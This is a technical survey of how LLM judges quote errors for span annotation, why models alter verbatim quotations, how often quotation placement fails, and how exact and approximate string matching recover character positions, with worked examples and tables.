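# LLM judges that must quote errors word for word: how quotations drift, how positions are lost, and what prevents it

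## How a judge's quotation is turned into a position in the text

A large language model (LLM) generates text by continuing the text it receives, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Researchers and companies now also use LLMs to evaluate writing, such as translations, summaries and reports generated from data. An LLM used this way is called an LLM judge. Many judges return a single score for a whole text. A score is enough to rank two translation systems, but it doesn't show an editor which words to change or let a researcher check what it is based on. Some judges therefore mark spans, which are continuous stretches of text with a start and an end. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs as Span Annotators* that marks tied to particular words are easier to explain and to act on than a rating.

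*Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) points out that older encoder models attach a label to every token of their input, while a generative model can refer to its input only by producing more text. The common workaround is to ask the judge to copy the faulty words, here called a quotation, and have an ordinary program search for them in the original text. The position assigned to the error therefore depends on the quotation.

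### What human annotators do

Much of the evidence comes from machine translation, where LLM judges imitate protocols designed for people. In direct assessment, the simplest protocol, an annotator reads a translation and gives it one number. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), trained annotators mark each error and assign it a category (such as accuracy/mistranslation or fluency/grammar) and a severity. A formula then converts the marks into a score, commonly by subtracting 5 points for each major error and 1 for each minor one.

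*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) lists some drawbacks of that formula. A text twice as long with twice the errors gets twice the penalty, and one mistake that affects two separate words can count twice. The paper's own protocol, also called Error Span Annotation (ESA), drops the error categories. Annotators mark spans as minor or major errors and then, with their marks in view, score the whole segment from 0 to 100. Since they mark only the translation, they click a special tag when something is missing. In a test on English–German translations, ESA ordered 94.9% of system pairs the same way as an earlier expert MQM campaign. A fresh round of MQM reached the same share, but ESA did not need MQM specialists. The newest variant, described in *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), puts several translations of one document side by side. With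 three on the screen, annotators needed 53.7 seconds per segment instead of 77.8.

In MQM and in both versions of ESA, a person marks the words on the screen and the software stores the position, so nobody has to copy the words. An LLM judge that follows the same guidelines needs another way to get from words to positions.

### From prompt to position

Semin and colleagues formally define the output for a text of *n* characters as a set of triples (start, end, category), with the end exclusive. If counting begins at 0, the span [4,12) covers characters 4 to 11, and its length is 12 − 4 = 8. Conventions differ, however. Semin and colleagues count from 1 in their formal definition, and the length formula in Kasner and colleagues includes the end character. A pipeline that mixes two conventions cuts off or adds a character at the edge of every span.

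The pipeline that Kasner and colleagues used is a good concrete case. Their prompt contains the error categories, the annotation guidelines, the source material and the text under evaluation. It asks for a list in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data, in which every entry has three fields:

- *reason*, a short sentence that justifies the annotation;
- *text*, the literal content of the span;
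- *type*, the number of the error category.

The prompt includes the purpose of the second field: "we will later identify the span using string matching". The explanation comes first so that the model generates it before choosing a quotation. This did not always help. Kasner and colleagues found cases, mostly from GPT-4o, where the judge marked a passage as an error after explaining that it agreed with the data.

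The detailed guidelines in the prompt mattered more than the request for reasons. In a preliminary comparison on 84 texts, removing the guidelines lowered agreement with the authors' own annotations from 0.20 to 0.11 for Llama 3.3 and from 0.25 to 0.20 for DeepSeek-R1, on a scale where 1 is perfect overlap. Removing the request for reasons made little difference. For text generated from data, the guidelines also set how much text the judge had to copy, by requiring the longest continuous span that covered the whole fact instead of a single word.

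Next, a program parses the reply. Kasner and colleagues used structured output, which forces the model's output to follow a format such as a JSON schema. For reasoning models without that feature, they removed the reasoning trace and took the last valid JSON object. Structured output ensures that a *text* field exists and contains a string, but it doesn't control the string's content.

The program then searches the original text for each string. In exact matching, only an identical string counts. The first character of the match gives the start, and the start plus the length of the quotation gives the end. This step is called placing, and a quotation with no match is an unplaced quotation. The pipeline has triples that it can score, display or store only after this step. Semin and colleagues separately count replies that the program cannot parse, quotations that match no part of the input,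 and category labels that are not on the list. Separate counts are useful because structured output can repair the first and third kinds of failure but not the second.

### A worked example

Take the sentence "The recieved documents was sent on the the 5th of May." It has 54 characters and three errors: the misspelling "recieved" at [4,12), the verb "was" at [23,26), which does not agree with its plural subject, and the doubled article "the the" at [35,42). Suppose a judge finds all three, rates each as minor (type 1), and returns this:

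```
{"annotations": [
  {"reason": "Spelling mistake.", "text": "received", "type": 1},
  {"reason": "Plural subject, singular verb.", "text": "was", "type": 1},
  {"reason": "The article appears twice.", "text": "the", "type": 1}
]}
```

The JSON is valid and every reason is right. Exact matching nevertheless gives three different outcomes.

| Quotation | Identical string in the text | Outcome |
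|---|---|---|
| "was" | [23,26) | placed correctly |
| "received" | none | unplaced, and the error is lost |
| "the" | [35,38) and [39,42) | two candidates |

The first row is how the method should work. In the second, the judge silently corrected the very misspelling it was reporting. "received" is an altered quotation, one that differs from the text it was meant to copy, and two swapped letters are enough to leave the program with nothing. The third quotation is a faithful copy of a word in the text, but it fits two places. A standard string search returns the earlier one, [35,38), which covers three of the seven characters in "the the". (The capital letter keeps the first word of the sentence out of the running. A search that ignores case would place the error at [0,3), where nothing is wrong.)

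How much this matters depends on whether the pipeline needs only a score or also the positions of the errors. Under the MQM formula, the sentence loses 3 points for three minor errors, whether or not the program can find the quotations. But the errors cover 18 character positions, and the program recovers only 6 of them.

### When the copy began to matter

Early LLM judges for translation calculated a score from the number of errors at each severity, without using the quoted words. Kocmi and Federmann (2023), in *GEMBA-MQM*, prompted GPT-4 with three fixed examples and asked for a list of errors sorted by severity, each line giving a category and then the faulty words in quotation marks, as in *fluency/register - "dir"*. They describe an earlier method, EAPrompt, as adding up the errors with weights of 25 for critical, 5 for major and 1 for minor. The two differences they name between EAPrompt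 and their own metric concern the prompting, not this calculation.

The tests of GEMBA-MQM did not depend on the quoted words either. The main measure was the share of system pairs that the metric ranked in the same order as human annotators, and GEMBA-MQM reached 96.5% in the preliminary results of the 2023 shared task at WMT, the annual machine translation conference. This is strong evidence that the metric ranks systems well, but it doesn't show whether the quotations can be located in the text. Some quotations in the prompt's own examples can't be. One example marks "wäre" as a grammar error in a German translation that contains the word twice, so a search can't tell which occurrence is meant. Another reports an omission by quoting "the account holder", English words that occur only in the source, so a search of the translation finds nothing. Neither is a problem for a metric that counts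 errors. *Same evaluation, more tokens* (2025) adapted the prompt to JSON for easier parsing and kept the entry for the omission, but with an empty string as its error span.

Parallel work began scoring positions about as early. *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023) introduced a prompt called AutoMQM. In the template reproduced in *Lost in the Source Language* (2024), its answers give the span first, then the category and severity. *From Jack of All Trades to Master of One* (2024) uses the name AutoMQM for any automatic metric that predicts MQM-style error spans. The 2023 paper compared the LLMs' spans with those of human annotators. The LLMs missed considerably fewer major errors than trained word-level evaluators but were less precise, and the two performed about equally well overall. *MQM-APE* (2024) likewise computed the precision of its spans from the positions of the words inside them.

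For the error span detection subtask of the 2025 WMT evaluation campaign, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, trained a model to output some surrounding context with each error span, so that a quotation like "the" would point to one place. The judge in *Rubric-as-Experts* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) copies spans from the translation. Lightweight post-processing first filters out invalid predictions, and a program then converts the remaining spans into a label for every word and compares these with the human labels. If a pipeline discards unplaced quotations at such a filtering step, they are scored as errors the judge never reported.

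Positions also matter when people work from the highlights. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) showed professional translators the errors from GEMBA as highlights they could keep, change or delete. The time per marked error fell from 71 seconds to 31, but the translators spent part of that time correcting highlights. In 23.3% of cases they moved a highlight by up to 20 characters, which meant deleting it and drawing a new one, and when they resized one they made it smaller 78.5% of the time. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan consider much of this work unnecessary because it doesn't affect the ESA score, and they told annotators in the guidelines that marking the rough area was good enough. A highlight that is a few characters off is tolerable for that purpose, but a missing one is a bigger problem because the translator has to find the error from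 scratch.

Lost positions matter more in a third use, where a developer turns the judge's spans into training labels for another model. No human looks at the individual positions, so the "recieved" whose position was lost is labeled as a correctly spelled word.

### How far judges agree with people

Recovering positions assumes that the errors a judge reports are worth locating. The broadest comparison with human annotation is by Kasner and colleagues, who ran six models on three tasks and measured the overlap between model and human spans in characters. When the category also had to match, the best model reached 0.33 on texts generated from data (o3-mini), 0.26 on translations (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 0.14 on propaganda techniques in news articles (Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking). Ignoring the category raised these figures to 0.46, 0.37 and 0.34. These scores are low, but so is agreement between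 people. On the data-to-text task, the strongest models roughly matched the agreement between two crowdworkers who had both passed a qualifying test. The models also cost far less, with o3-mini at $3.60 per thousand texts and the crowdworkers at about $500.

In a manual check that hid which model had produced each annotation, 49.5% of 216 LLM annotations were judged fully correct. By the same method, 45.3% of 108 human annotations were, all from the data-to-text task. The correct LLM annotations overlapped only 24% with the human ones when categories had to match, so a good part of the measured disagreement comes from real errors that the human reference lacks or categorizes differently. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the absolute numbers are a poor guide to current ones, but a better model would not fix the weakness of the human reference.

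Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, are more pessimistic, concluding that no LLM reached the level of agreement between two groups of crowdworkers. On short hotel descriptions, in the set with longer source texts, GPT-4o marked 258 spans, while the human groups marked 176 and 154. o3-mini marked very few spans, but did so accurately. But in the set with shorter source texts, GPT-4o's agreement score with one human group was 0.147, higher than the 0.106 between the two human groups. Human agreement is a weak standard here, since only 24% of the crowdworkers had passed the attention checks.

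With agreement at this level, it is easy to overlook a failure to locate a quotation in the text. If the quotation "received" can't be located, the overlap falls by exactly as much as if the judge had never found the misspelling, so the final figure doesn't show which happened.

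## Why models change text they are told to copy

An LLM writes a quotation the way it writes any other text, one token at a time, even though the original is in its input. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and picks one of the highest-scoring tokens. The quotation is exact only if the model picks the next token of the original at every step.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, looked at how close these choices are. If *x* is the token that comes next in the original, its source margin is its own logit minus the highest logit of any other token:

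margin = logit(*x*) − max logit(*v*), over all tokens *v* other than *x*

A model that always takes the top-scoring token copies correctly as long as the correct token's margin over the alternatives is positive. In Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, most copied tokens had a large positive margin. Errors inside a copy typically occurred where the margin had dropped just below zero. In one case, the model was copying a random key and wrote "Ipv" for "IPv", but copied every character around it correctly. The margin is also close to zero when a model stops copying in the wrong place. A model copies too much when the next word of the original still scores slightly above the token that should follow the quotation. It can also stop early. When asked to copy a full laboratory procedure, the model stopped after the first sentence because the margin turned negative at the first word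 of the second.

Many pipelines draw tokens at random according to their scores, so they can pick a wrong token even when the margin is positive. If only two tokens are in contention and the margin is 3, the chance of picking the wrong one is 4.7% at temperature 1 (the setting that controls the randomness), 0.2% at temperature 0.5, and zero at temperature 0.

When a judge quotes an error, stopping in the wrong place usually does less harm than changing a character. A quotation that is too short or too long is still a string from the original, so the program finds it and only one end of the span is wrong. If a character in the middle is wrong, exact matching fails and the program can't locate the span at all.

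### How transformers copy

LLMs are transformers, networks in which components called attention heads pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd et al., 2025) explains the best-known copying mechanism, the induction head. Suppose "waxwing" occurs in the input as the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". When the model writes "w" again, an induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier "w" and raises the score of "ax". The head finds the token to copy by matching earlier text to what the model has just written, so it doesn't need the word's position in the text.

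That works well if the last few tokens occur in only one place. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested text in which they recur. They asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy strings made of two symbols, between 128 and about 4,000 symbols long, and to convert lists of measurements into Python lists. All three models failed on a substantial fraction of the inputs, and their accuracy often fell well below 50% on longer ones. In a separate test, the researchers repeated a block of 4 to 10 symbols up to a length of 1,000 and then flipped some symbols at random. The models copied worse when fewer symbols were flipped. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) report the same contrast with letters in *Copying Under Repetition*. Frontier models copied random strings almost perfectly but wrote too many or too few letters when copying long runs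 of a single letter.

Wen and colleagues conclude that models copy this way because training steers them toward a mixture of two methods, finding the right position and matching the local context. The architecture doesn't force them to. They prove that a one-layer transformer with the usual ways of encoding position can't copy every string of up to five symbols drawn from a two-symbol alphabet, but that two layers are enough for much longer strings. In a small model they trained, the last layer attended to the correct symbol and also, at regular intervals, to wrong ones nearby.

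A judge rarely has to quote a thousand repeating symbols, so these failure rates don't transfer to ordinary prose, but a model copying prose still matches local context. If one clause of a contract begins "The tenant shall notify the landlord" and another "The tenant shall pay the landlord", a model quoting the first could switch to the second after "The tenant shall". The copying tests make this error plausible, but they don't measure it.

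Feucht and colleagues also found a second way of copying. Besides token induction heads, which pass on one token at a time, models have concept induction heads, which attend to the end of a word made of several tokens and pass on its meaning. The researchers switched off groups of heads in four open models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters and had them copy or translate lists of ten words. Without its token heads, Llama-2-7b could no longer copy nonsense, but it could still translate and still copy English words. Without its concept heads, it got worse at translations, synonyms and antonyms, while exact copying was unaffected. (The results for Pythia-6.9b, the oldest of the four models, were less clear.)

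When researchers switched off 32 token heads in Llama-2-7b, the model paraphrased a sentence it had to copy. It dropped the phrase "not without pleasure" and changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines". Llama-3-8b, treated the same way, rewrote a Python loop as a list comprehension. Altered quotations often look like this, keeping the meaning but changing the string. The experiment shows that a model can copy by meaning when exact copying fails, but it doesn't measure how often an intact judge does so.

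For correct text, it hardly matters whether the heads that copy tokens or the heads that copy meaning dominate, because both lead to the same tokens. They can lead to different tokens when the text contains an error. "Recieved" and "received" have the same meaning, so copying the meaning doesn't preserve the misspelling.

### Faulty text is the hardest to copy

The errors a judge has to quote are the passages to which a language model assigns the lowest probability. Typos, plural subjects with singular verbs, doubled articles and false dates all depart from what usually comes next. The source margin should therefore be narrowest at the characters that make the passage an error.

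The clearest test of this idea is *Resisting Correction*, a task described in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). The prompt contains an instruction to repeat the input, two ordinary sentences with their exact copies, and then the sentence "We suspect that larger language models will follow prios over directions." The test compares how likely the model is to continue its copy with "prios" or with "priors". Small models typically repeated the typo, while larger ones corrected it more often. Surprisingly, fine-tuning for instruction-following seemed to make the problem worse in two model series.

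Later work suggests that larger or newer models don't necessarily correct what they quote. In some model families, accuracy fell as models grew but rose again at the largest sizes. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that a single demonstration in the prompt flattened or reversed the decline on every task of this kind that it tested. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 all did better on *Resisting Correction* the more they reasoned before answering.

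A judge's task is harder than this test in one respect, though, because the judge has to look for errors in the text as well as copy from it. If the output format puts the explanation first, the judge may write "should be 'received'" and then have to quote "recieved". Its context then contains both spellings, and an induction head can copy from either. This is a guess based on the mechanism, but it would be easy to check by running the same judge with the two fields in the opposite order.

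Models also seem to recover the intended word while reading. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) identified neurons and attention heads that correct typos internally. Some of these neurons are in early layers and some in late ones, and either group can correct typos without the other. This helps a model answer a badly typed question. It may also mean that the correct spelling is already available when the model starts copying, although the study examined understanding typos rather than quoting them.

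### How often quotations fail

The comparison by Semin and colleagues comes closest to a judge's actual work. They used four tasks:

- names of people, organizations and places, in 7,523 texts in thirteen languages;
- grammatical errors in 504 English texts by learners;
- translation errors in 867 texts in nine languages;
- a synthetic search for word patterns in 1,000 sequences of about 100 random English words.

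The models either tagged a full copy of the text, gave character positions (with or without position numbers inserted into the input), or returned quotations in JSON (with or without a number identifying which occurrence was meant). The researchers also tested LogitMatch, their own method, which permits only quotations that exist in the input, and ran the JSON formats with and without structured output. The models were Qwen3-8B, Mistral Small 24B, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5-mini, by default without reasoning. Each ran with five random seeds, and the results varied little between seeds, with an average standard deviation of 0.5 to 1 F1 point, depending on the task.

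Semin and colleagues average the rate of unplaced quotations for each format over the open models and all four tasks. This average combines learner texts full of mistakes with sequences of correctly spelled words, so it can't show how much harder the mistakes are to copy.

Unusual spacing can be enough to make a model change the text it copies. One text in the first task mentions the mayor of "Saint - Gaudens" in the "Haute - Garonne" region, with spaces around the hyphens because the dataset separates punctuation from words. Llama 3.3 70B found both places and returned "Saint-Gaudens" and "Haute-Garonne". Both answers are right, but neither string occurs in the text. The task with learner texts has the same spacing, and LogitMatch improved the results only on these two tasks.

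The best current models almost never misquote clean text. In *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), fourteen models answered 222 clinical questions from four medical guidelines and had to support each claim with a short verbatim quotation. The share of quotations that passed the check was 100.0% for claude-opus-5 and 98.9% for claude-sonnet-5, but only 69.0% for the smaller claude-haiku-4.5. The check accepted changes in case, minor differences in symbols and an ellipsis in the middle, so these figures are upper limits for exact matching. High scores here are encouraging for citing sources, but they are weak evidence that models can quote errors accurately, because the guidelines are edited prose with few mistakes to correct.

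Other pipelines lose far more. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) describes a system that extracted facts about some 410,000 plant and animal species, with a quotation for each fact. The system rejected 9.46% of about 10.84 million candidate answers because the quotation was not in the source text. Excluding the 37.47% of candidates that were blank because the model had declined to answer, the rejection rate is about 15%. The filter can't distinguish altered quotations from invented ones, so the 15% includes both.

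Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová (2025) found even higher failure rates in *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?*, where they asked open models to find the shortest passages supporting a claim, using 186 pairs of claims and texts in Czech or Slovak. The instructions allowed only passages that appear verbatim in the text, but nothing enforced this. Mixtral 8x7B produced invalid output for 61.8% of the samples, the most of any model, and Qwen2.5 72B did best. Larger models were generally more reliable, but Llama 3.1 8B had about as many invalid samples as the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, and gpt-oss-120b did unexpectedly badly. These rates are per sample, and a sample can contain several quotations. If every reply had three quotations and one bad quotation made the whole reply invalid, a failure rate of about 27% per quotation would produce Mixtral's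 result.

Long passages are difficult even for newer models. In the benchmark by Zhang, Gao and colleagues, three small open models reproduced on average 77% of code snippets exactly, 62% of passages from scientific articles, 55% of random keys and 14% of contract clauses. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of the three commercial-scale models tested, reached 56% on the contracts. The benchmark is stricter than a judge's pipeline because it fails any copy that starts or ends in the wrong place, even if every character in it is right. Fine-tuning on the tasks raised the small models' average across all four kinds of text from 52% to 91%, so much of their initial failure probably came from uncertainty about what to return rather than an inability to copy it.

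### The kinds of alteration

Failure rates combine very different changes. The table gives an example of each kind and the evidence that it happens.

| Alteration | Searched text | Quotation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling or grammar | "documents was" | "documents were" | tested directly, mostly on older models |
| Changed case | "IPv" | "Ipv" | observed |
| Changed spaces around hyphens | "Saint - Gaudens" | "Saint-Gaudens" | observed |
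| Changed quotation marks or Unicode | “final” | "final" | plausible; no separate count |
| JSON escaping | `a \"hardy\" plant` | `a "hardy" plant` | observed; no separate count |
| Dropped or merged words | "on the the 5th" | "on the 5th" | observed with heads switched off |
| Ellipsis | "sent on the the 5th of May" | "sent ... May" | has its own category in one check |
| Paraphrase | "comments to his lines" | "comments on his lines" | observed with heads switched off |
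| Corrected fact | "the 5th of May" | "the 6th of May" | reported without a count |

Citing earlier work, Semin and colleagues say LLMs tend to correct typos, change capitals and correct facts, but they don't count these changes separately. The check in *Verifiable by Construction* separates formatting changes from ellipses. Claude-haiku-4.5 had the largest share of quotations that passed only because the check ignored formatting, yet it had the lowest pass rate of the three Claude models. In that model, at least, formatting changes and outright miscopying seem to go together.

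A program can undo many formatting changes by converting the quotation and the source text to the same form before searching, but finding a quotation with a changed word requires approximate matching.

JSON escaping is a special case because a quotation can fail a check even when the model copied it exactly. A double quotation mark inside a JSON string must be written with a backslash before it. The species pipeline stored its source texts as JSON, and a later check searched them without decoding them, so any quotation containing a double quotation mark failed. The check found only 90.12% of the stored quotations, although all of them had passed the pipeline's own filter. Escaping explains part of the gap, as does evidence from fields outside the searched text. Decoding the text before searching prevents the escaping failures.

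The reverse fault occurs when a judge quotes a passage that contains quotation marks and leaves out the backslash before them. The first inner mark then ends the string. Without structured output, the reply usually becomes invalid JSON. Structured output forces the model to continue as if the quotation were complete, so the JSON is valid but the quotation is cut short.

Fact corrections that judges make while quoting should be measured more than they have been. A judge that compares a report with its data has in its prompt both the right figure and the wrong one it must quote. If the report gives the date as 5 May and the data give it as 6 May, the pipeline can't find a quotation with "6 May" in the report, so it loses the factual error the judge was meant to find. Merging "the the" into "the" is worse than dropping most other words for the same reason, because the deleted word was the error.

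### Why longer quotations fail more often

A quotation matches its source exactly only if every token is right, so longer quotations are more likely to fail. If each token independently has the same chance *p* of being wrong, a quotation of *L* tokens matches with probability (1 − *p*)^*L*.

| Chance of an error per token | 10 tokens | 50 tokens | 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 86% |
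| 0.5% | 95% | 78% | 47% |
| 2% | 82% | 36% | 5% |

A model that miscopies one token in 200 (*p* = 0.5%) makes an error in about one in twenty short phrases, but in more than one in five quotations of 50 tokens, roughly the length of a long sentence. Prompts that ask for the whole stretch of text behind a wrong fact, as the data-to-text guidelines of Kasner and colleagues do, therefore make copying errors more likely. Models may also quote more than they need to. On the learner texts in Semin and colleagues' experiments, models returning quotations covered more than three times as much text as the reference annotations (198.0 characters against 59.2).

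This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that *p* is constant. The margins measured in Qwen3-8B suggest that most tokens carry little risk of a copying error, but a few are risky. A more realistic version multiplies together a separate factor (1 − *p*ᵢ) for each token, where *p*ᵢ is the chance of an error at token *i* after copying everything before it correctly. This product doesn't require independence.

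Suppose a misspelled word is a single token that the model has a 20% chance of correcting, and every other token has a 0.1% chance of being miscopied. A 10-token quotation that includes the misspelling is then copied exactly 79% of the time, and a 50-token one 76% of the time. Shortening the quotation hardly helps in this case, because most of the risk comes from the misspelled token, which the judge has to quote to report the error.

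Failures can also cluster within a text. Both place names in the "Saint - Gaudens" sentence failed for the same reason, and every other hyphenated name in a text with that spacing is at similar risk. An average failure rate of 5% can therefore mean that a judge loses one error in twenty across all texts, or nearly all the errors in a few oddly formatted ones.

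## Searching for a quotation that does not match exactly

When exact matching finds nothing, the program can drop the quotation or search again with looser rules. Looser rules can recover an altered quotation, but they can also put the error on a passage the judge never meant. A sensible search runs from strict to loose and moves on only when a step finds nothing:

1. Search for the identical string.
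2. Convert the quotation and the text to a common form, with the same spacing, quotation marks, Unicode characters and case, and search for the identical string again.
3. Search for the most similar passage and accept it if the similarity reaches a threshold.
4. Give up and record the quotation as unplaced.

### Normalizing without losing the positions

Normalizing text, or converting it to a common form, changes its length, but the positions must refer to the original. In the experiments by Semin and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B returned "Saint - Gaudens" as "Saint-Gaudens". Removing the spaces around the hyphen makes the two strings identical but shortens the name in the text from 15 characters to 13. If the program applied the normalized positions to the original text, it would cut off the last two letters of the name and start every later span two characters too early. After "Haute - Garonne",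 which is in the same sentence, the shift would be four characters.

An offset map prevents this. While the program builds the normalized text, it stores where each character's original starts and ends. If "Saint - Gaudens" begins at 0, the stored starts are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 14. A match at [*a*,*b*) in the normalized text maps to the original text from the stored start of character *a* to the stored end of character *b* − 1. For the whole name, this gives [0,15), which includes the spaces.

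The map needs both starts and ends because characters can split or merge. Case folding, a kind of lowercasing meant for comparisons, turns the German "ß" into "ss", and Unicode normalization can merge a letter and a separate accent into one character. Byte positions also stop matching character positions after a character like "ß", which takes up two bytes in the common UTF-8 encoding. The Elixir version of LangExtract, Google's library for extracting information from text, returns byte positions, and its documentation shows how to verify them by using them to extract the passage from the source.

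Character positions are easy to get wrong. An audit of langextract-rust (2026), a Rust version of the LangExtract library, listed six correctness bugs, including one in how approximate matching calculated character positions and another in the positions of merged pieces of text. The developers fixed the merging bug by taking the merged text directly from the original.

A pipeline can also clean the text before the model sees it. In *NER4all or Context is All You Need*, Hiltmann, Dröge and colleagues (2025) removed line breaks and hyphenation from a 1921 travel guide to Berlin and standardized the spaces before GPT-4o looked for names. For a judge, however, such cleaning can delete errors, such as a doubled space. Normalizing only for the search keeps the errors in the text, but the search may still match a correct passage instead. If the error is a missing capital in "monday", a search that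 ignores case can land on a correct "Monday". It therefore makes sense to normalize spaces and quotation marks first and to ignore case only if that fails.

### Finding the most similar passage

Approximate matching usually relies on edit distance (also called Levenshtein distance), the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. Hikal, Nasreldin and Hamdi (2025), in *MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, convert it into a similarity between 0 and 1:

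similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer string

This formula compares two complete strings, so the program first has to find the part of the text to compare. Comparing "received" with the whole example sentence about the documents would give a similarity of at most 0.15, because turning the word into the sentence would take at least 46 insertions.

A small change to the standard edit-distance algorithm finds the right part. Let the quotation *q* have *m* characters and the text *x* have *n*. The program fills a table in which D[*i*][*j*] is the smallest number of edits between the first *i* characters of the quotation and any stretch of text that ends after character *j*:

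```
D[0][j] = 0    for every j
D[i][0] = i    for every i
D[i][j] = min( D[i-1][j-1] + (0 if q[i] = x[j], else 1),
               D[i-1][j] + 1,
               D[i][j-1] + 1 )
```

Because the top row is all zeros, a match can begin anywhere in the text without adding to the edit distance. (In ordinary edit distance, that row counts up from 0 to *n*.) The smallest number in the bottom row is the edit distance of the best match, and its column gives the end position. To find the start, the program traces the choices back to the top row. For "received", the bottom row is lowest in column 12, with a value of 2, and the trace leads back to column 4, so the match is "recieved" at [4,12). The work grows with *m* × *n*. A 50-character quotation in a text of 5,000 characters needs about 250,000 cells, which is a trivial amount of computation compared with running the judge.

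The edges of such a match are less certain than its location. Suppose the judge corrects the verb and returns "documents were". Four passages are equally close, at three edits each: "documents w", "documents wa", "documents was", and "documents was" plus the space after it. Trimming spaces at the edges and extending the match to whole words turns all four into [13,26), the correct span. Without such a rule, the result depends on how the program breaks ties.

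Local alignment is a variant that also lets the ends of the quotation go unmatched. It adds points for matching characters, subtracts points for edits and keeps the highest-scoring pair of passages. This is useful when the judge has attached a comment to the quotation. But a short stretch of a long quotation can produce the best score, so the program should also require the match to cover most of the quotation.

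### Why one threshold treats short and long quotations differently

"received" and "recieved" differ by two edits over 8 characters, so their similarity is 0.75. If the judge quotes "received documents" instead, the same two edits are spread over 18 characters and the similarity is 0.89. A threshold of 0.8 rejects the first quotation and accepts the second, although the judge made the same change in both. The number of edits a threshold allows depends on the length:

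| Length in characters | Edits allowed at 0.8 | Edits allowed at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 14 | 2 | 1 |
| 18 | 3 | 1 |
| 50 | 10 | 5 |

(The table assumes that the quotation and the passage are equally long.)

Many errors fall in the top rows. In the reference annotations that Semin and colleagues used, spans averaged 4.2 characters for learners' grammatical errors, 8.8 for names and 13.7 for translation errors. So for a typical grammatical error, approximate matching at either threshold finds nothing that exact matching would miss. In a 50-character quotation, by contrast, ten edits are enough to replace a name or a date.

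In the data Hikal and colleagues used, one question asks about the swimmer Petra van Staveren, and the answer calls her "Petra van Stoveren". If a judge corrects the spelling while quoting the full name, the similarity is 0.94, which passes their threshold of 0.9, but if it quotes only "Staveren", the similarity is 0.875 and the quotation fails.

Counting a swap of two neighboring letters as a single edit, as the Damerau–Levenshtein distance does, raises the score of "received" to 0.875, which passes the 0.8 threshold. Lowering the threshold for short quotations is riskier. If the judge returns only "were" for the faulty "was", the two words are three edits apart, but "re" and "ieve", both fragments of "recieved", are only two edits from "were". With a threshold low enough to accept "was", the search would pick one of these fragments instead.

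### Confident matches to the wrong passage

A high similarity doesn't guarantee the right passage. Suppose a doctor prescribed 15 mg twice a day, and the text under evaluation reads "Give 15 mg at 8 am and 50 mg at 8 pm." The judge notices the evening dose but corrects it while quoting, and returns "15 mg at 8 pm". The text has two candidates:

| Passage | Position | Edits | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
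| "15 mg at 8 am" | [5,18) | 1 | 0.92 |
| "50 mg at 8 pm" | [23,36) | 2 | 0.85 |

Even at the strict threshold of 0.9, the program picks the morning dose, which contains no error, and leaves the dangerous evening dose unmarked. The obvious safeguard of refusing any match in which a digit differs makes things worse here, because it rules out the evening dose and leaves the morning dose, which differs from the quotation only in a letter.

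Starting with exact matching doesn't always help either. If the judge had returned only "15 mg", the search would have stopped at step 1, because the morning dose contains that exact string. The same thing happens when a text spells a word correctly in one place and incorrectly in another.

The risk is highest when the error involves a single character. A misspelled word or wrong digit is one edit away from its correct form, which often occurs elsewhere in the same text. Approximate matching tolerates such small differences, so it can match the correct form instead of the error the judge is reporting.

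Approximate matching can also accept errors that the judge made up and that exact matching would discard. Suppose a text correctly contains "received documents" and the judge reports the misspelling "recieved documents". Exact matching finds nothing, so the false report is dropped. Approximate matching finds the correct words, at a similarity of 0.89, and marks them as an error. The similarity is the same in the running example, where the judge found a real error but miscopied the quotation, so no threshold can separate the two cases.

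### How published pipelines place quotations

Kasner and colleagues use exact matching and start the search for each quotation right after the previous match. The program ignores any quotation it can't find. Repeated words can be matched to successive occurrences this way, but only if the judge lists the errors in the order they appear in the text. If the judge in the running example reported "the" before "was", the search for "was" would begin at position 38 and miss the verb at 23, even though the judge copied it exactly. Adding approximate matching to a forward search would increase the risk of missing quotations, because after a single false match near the end of the text, the program could no longer find any earlier passage.

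In Mu-SHROOM, a shared task at the SemEval-2025 workshop, systems marked hallucinated passages in LLM answers in 14 languages. Huang, He and colleagues (2025), whose entry had the best average rank, compared three ways of locating an identified error in the answer in *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3*. On the English test set, with background information retrieved for each question, they measured overlap with the human annotations as the number of characters marked by both the system and the annotators, divided by the number marked by either.

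| What the model returns | How the system finds the position | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| The false text itself | Exact matching | 0.56 |
| A corrected answer with as few changes as possible | Comparison with the original, word by word | 0.53 |
| A list of false facts | An LLM maps each fact to the text | 0.22 |

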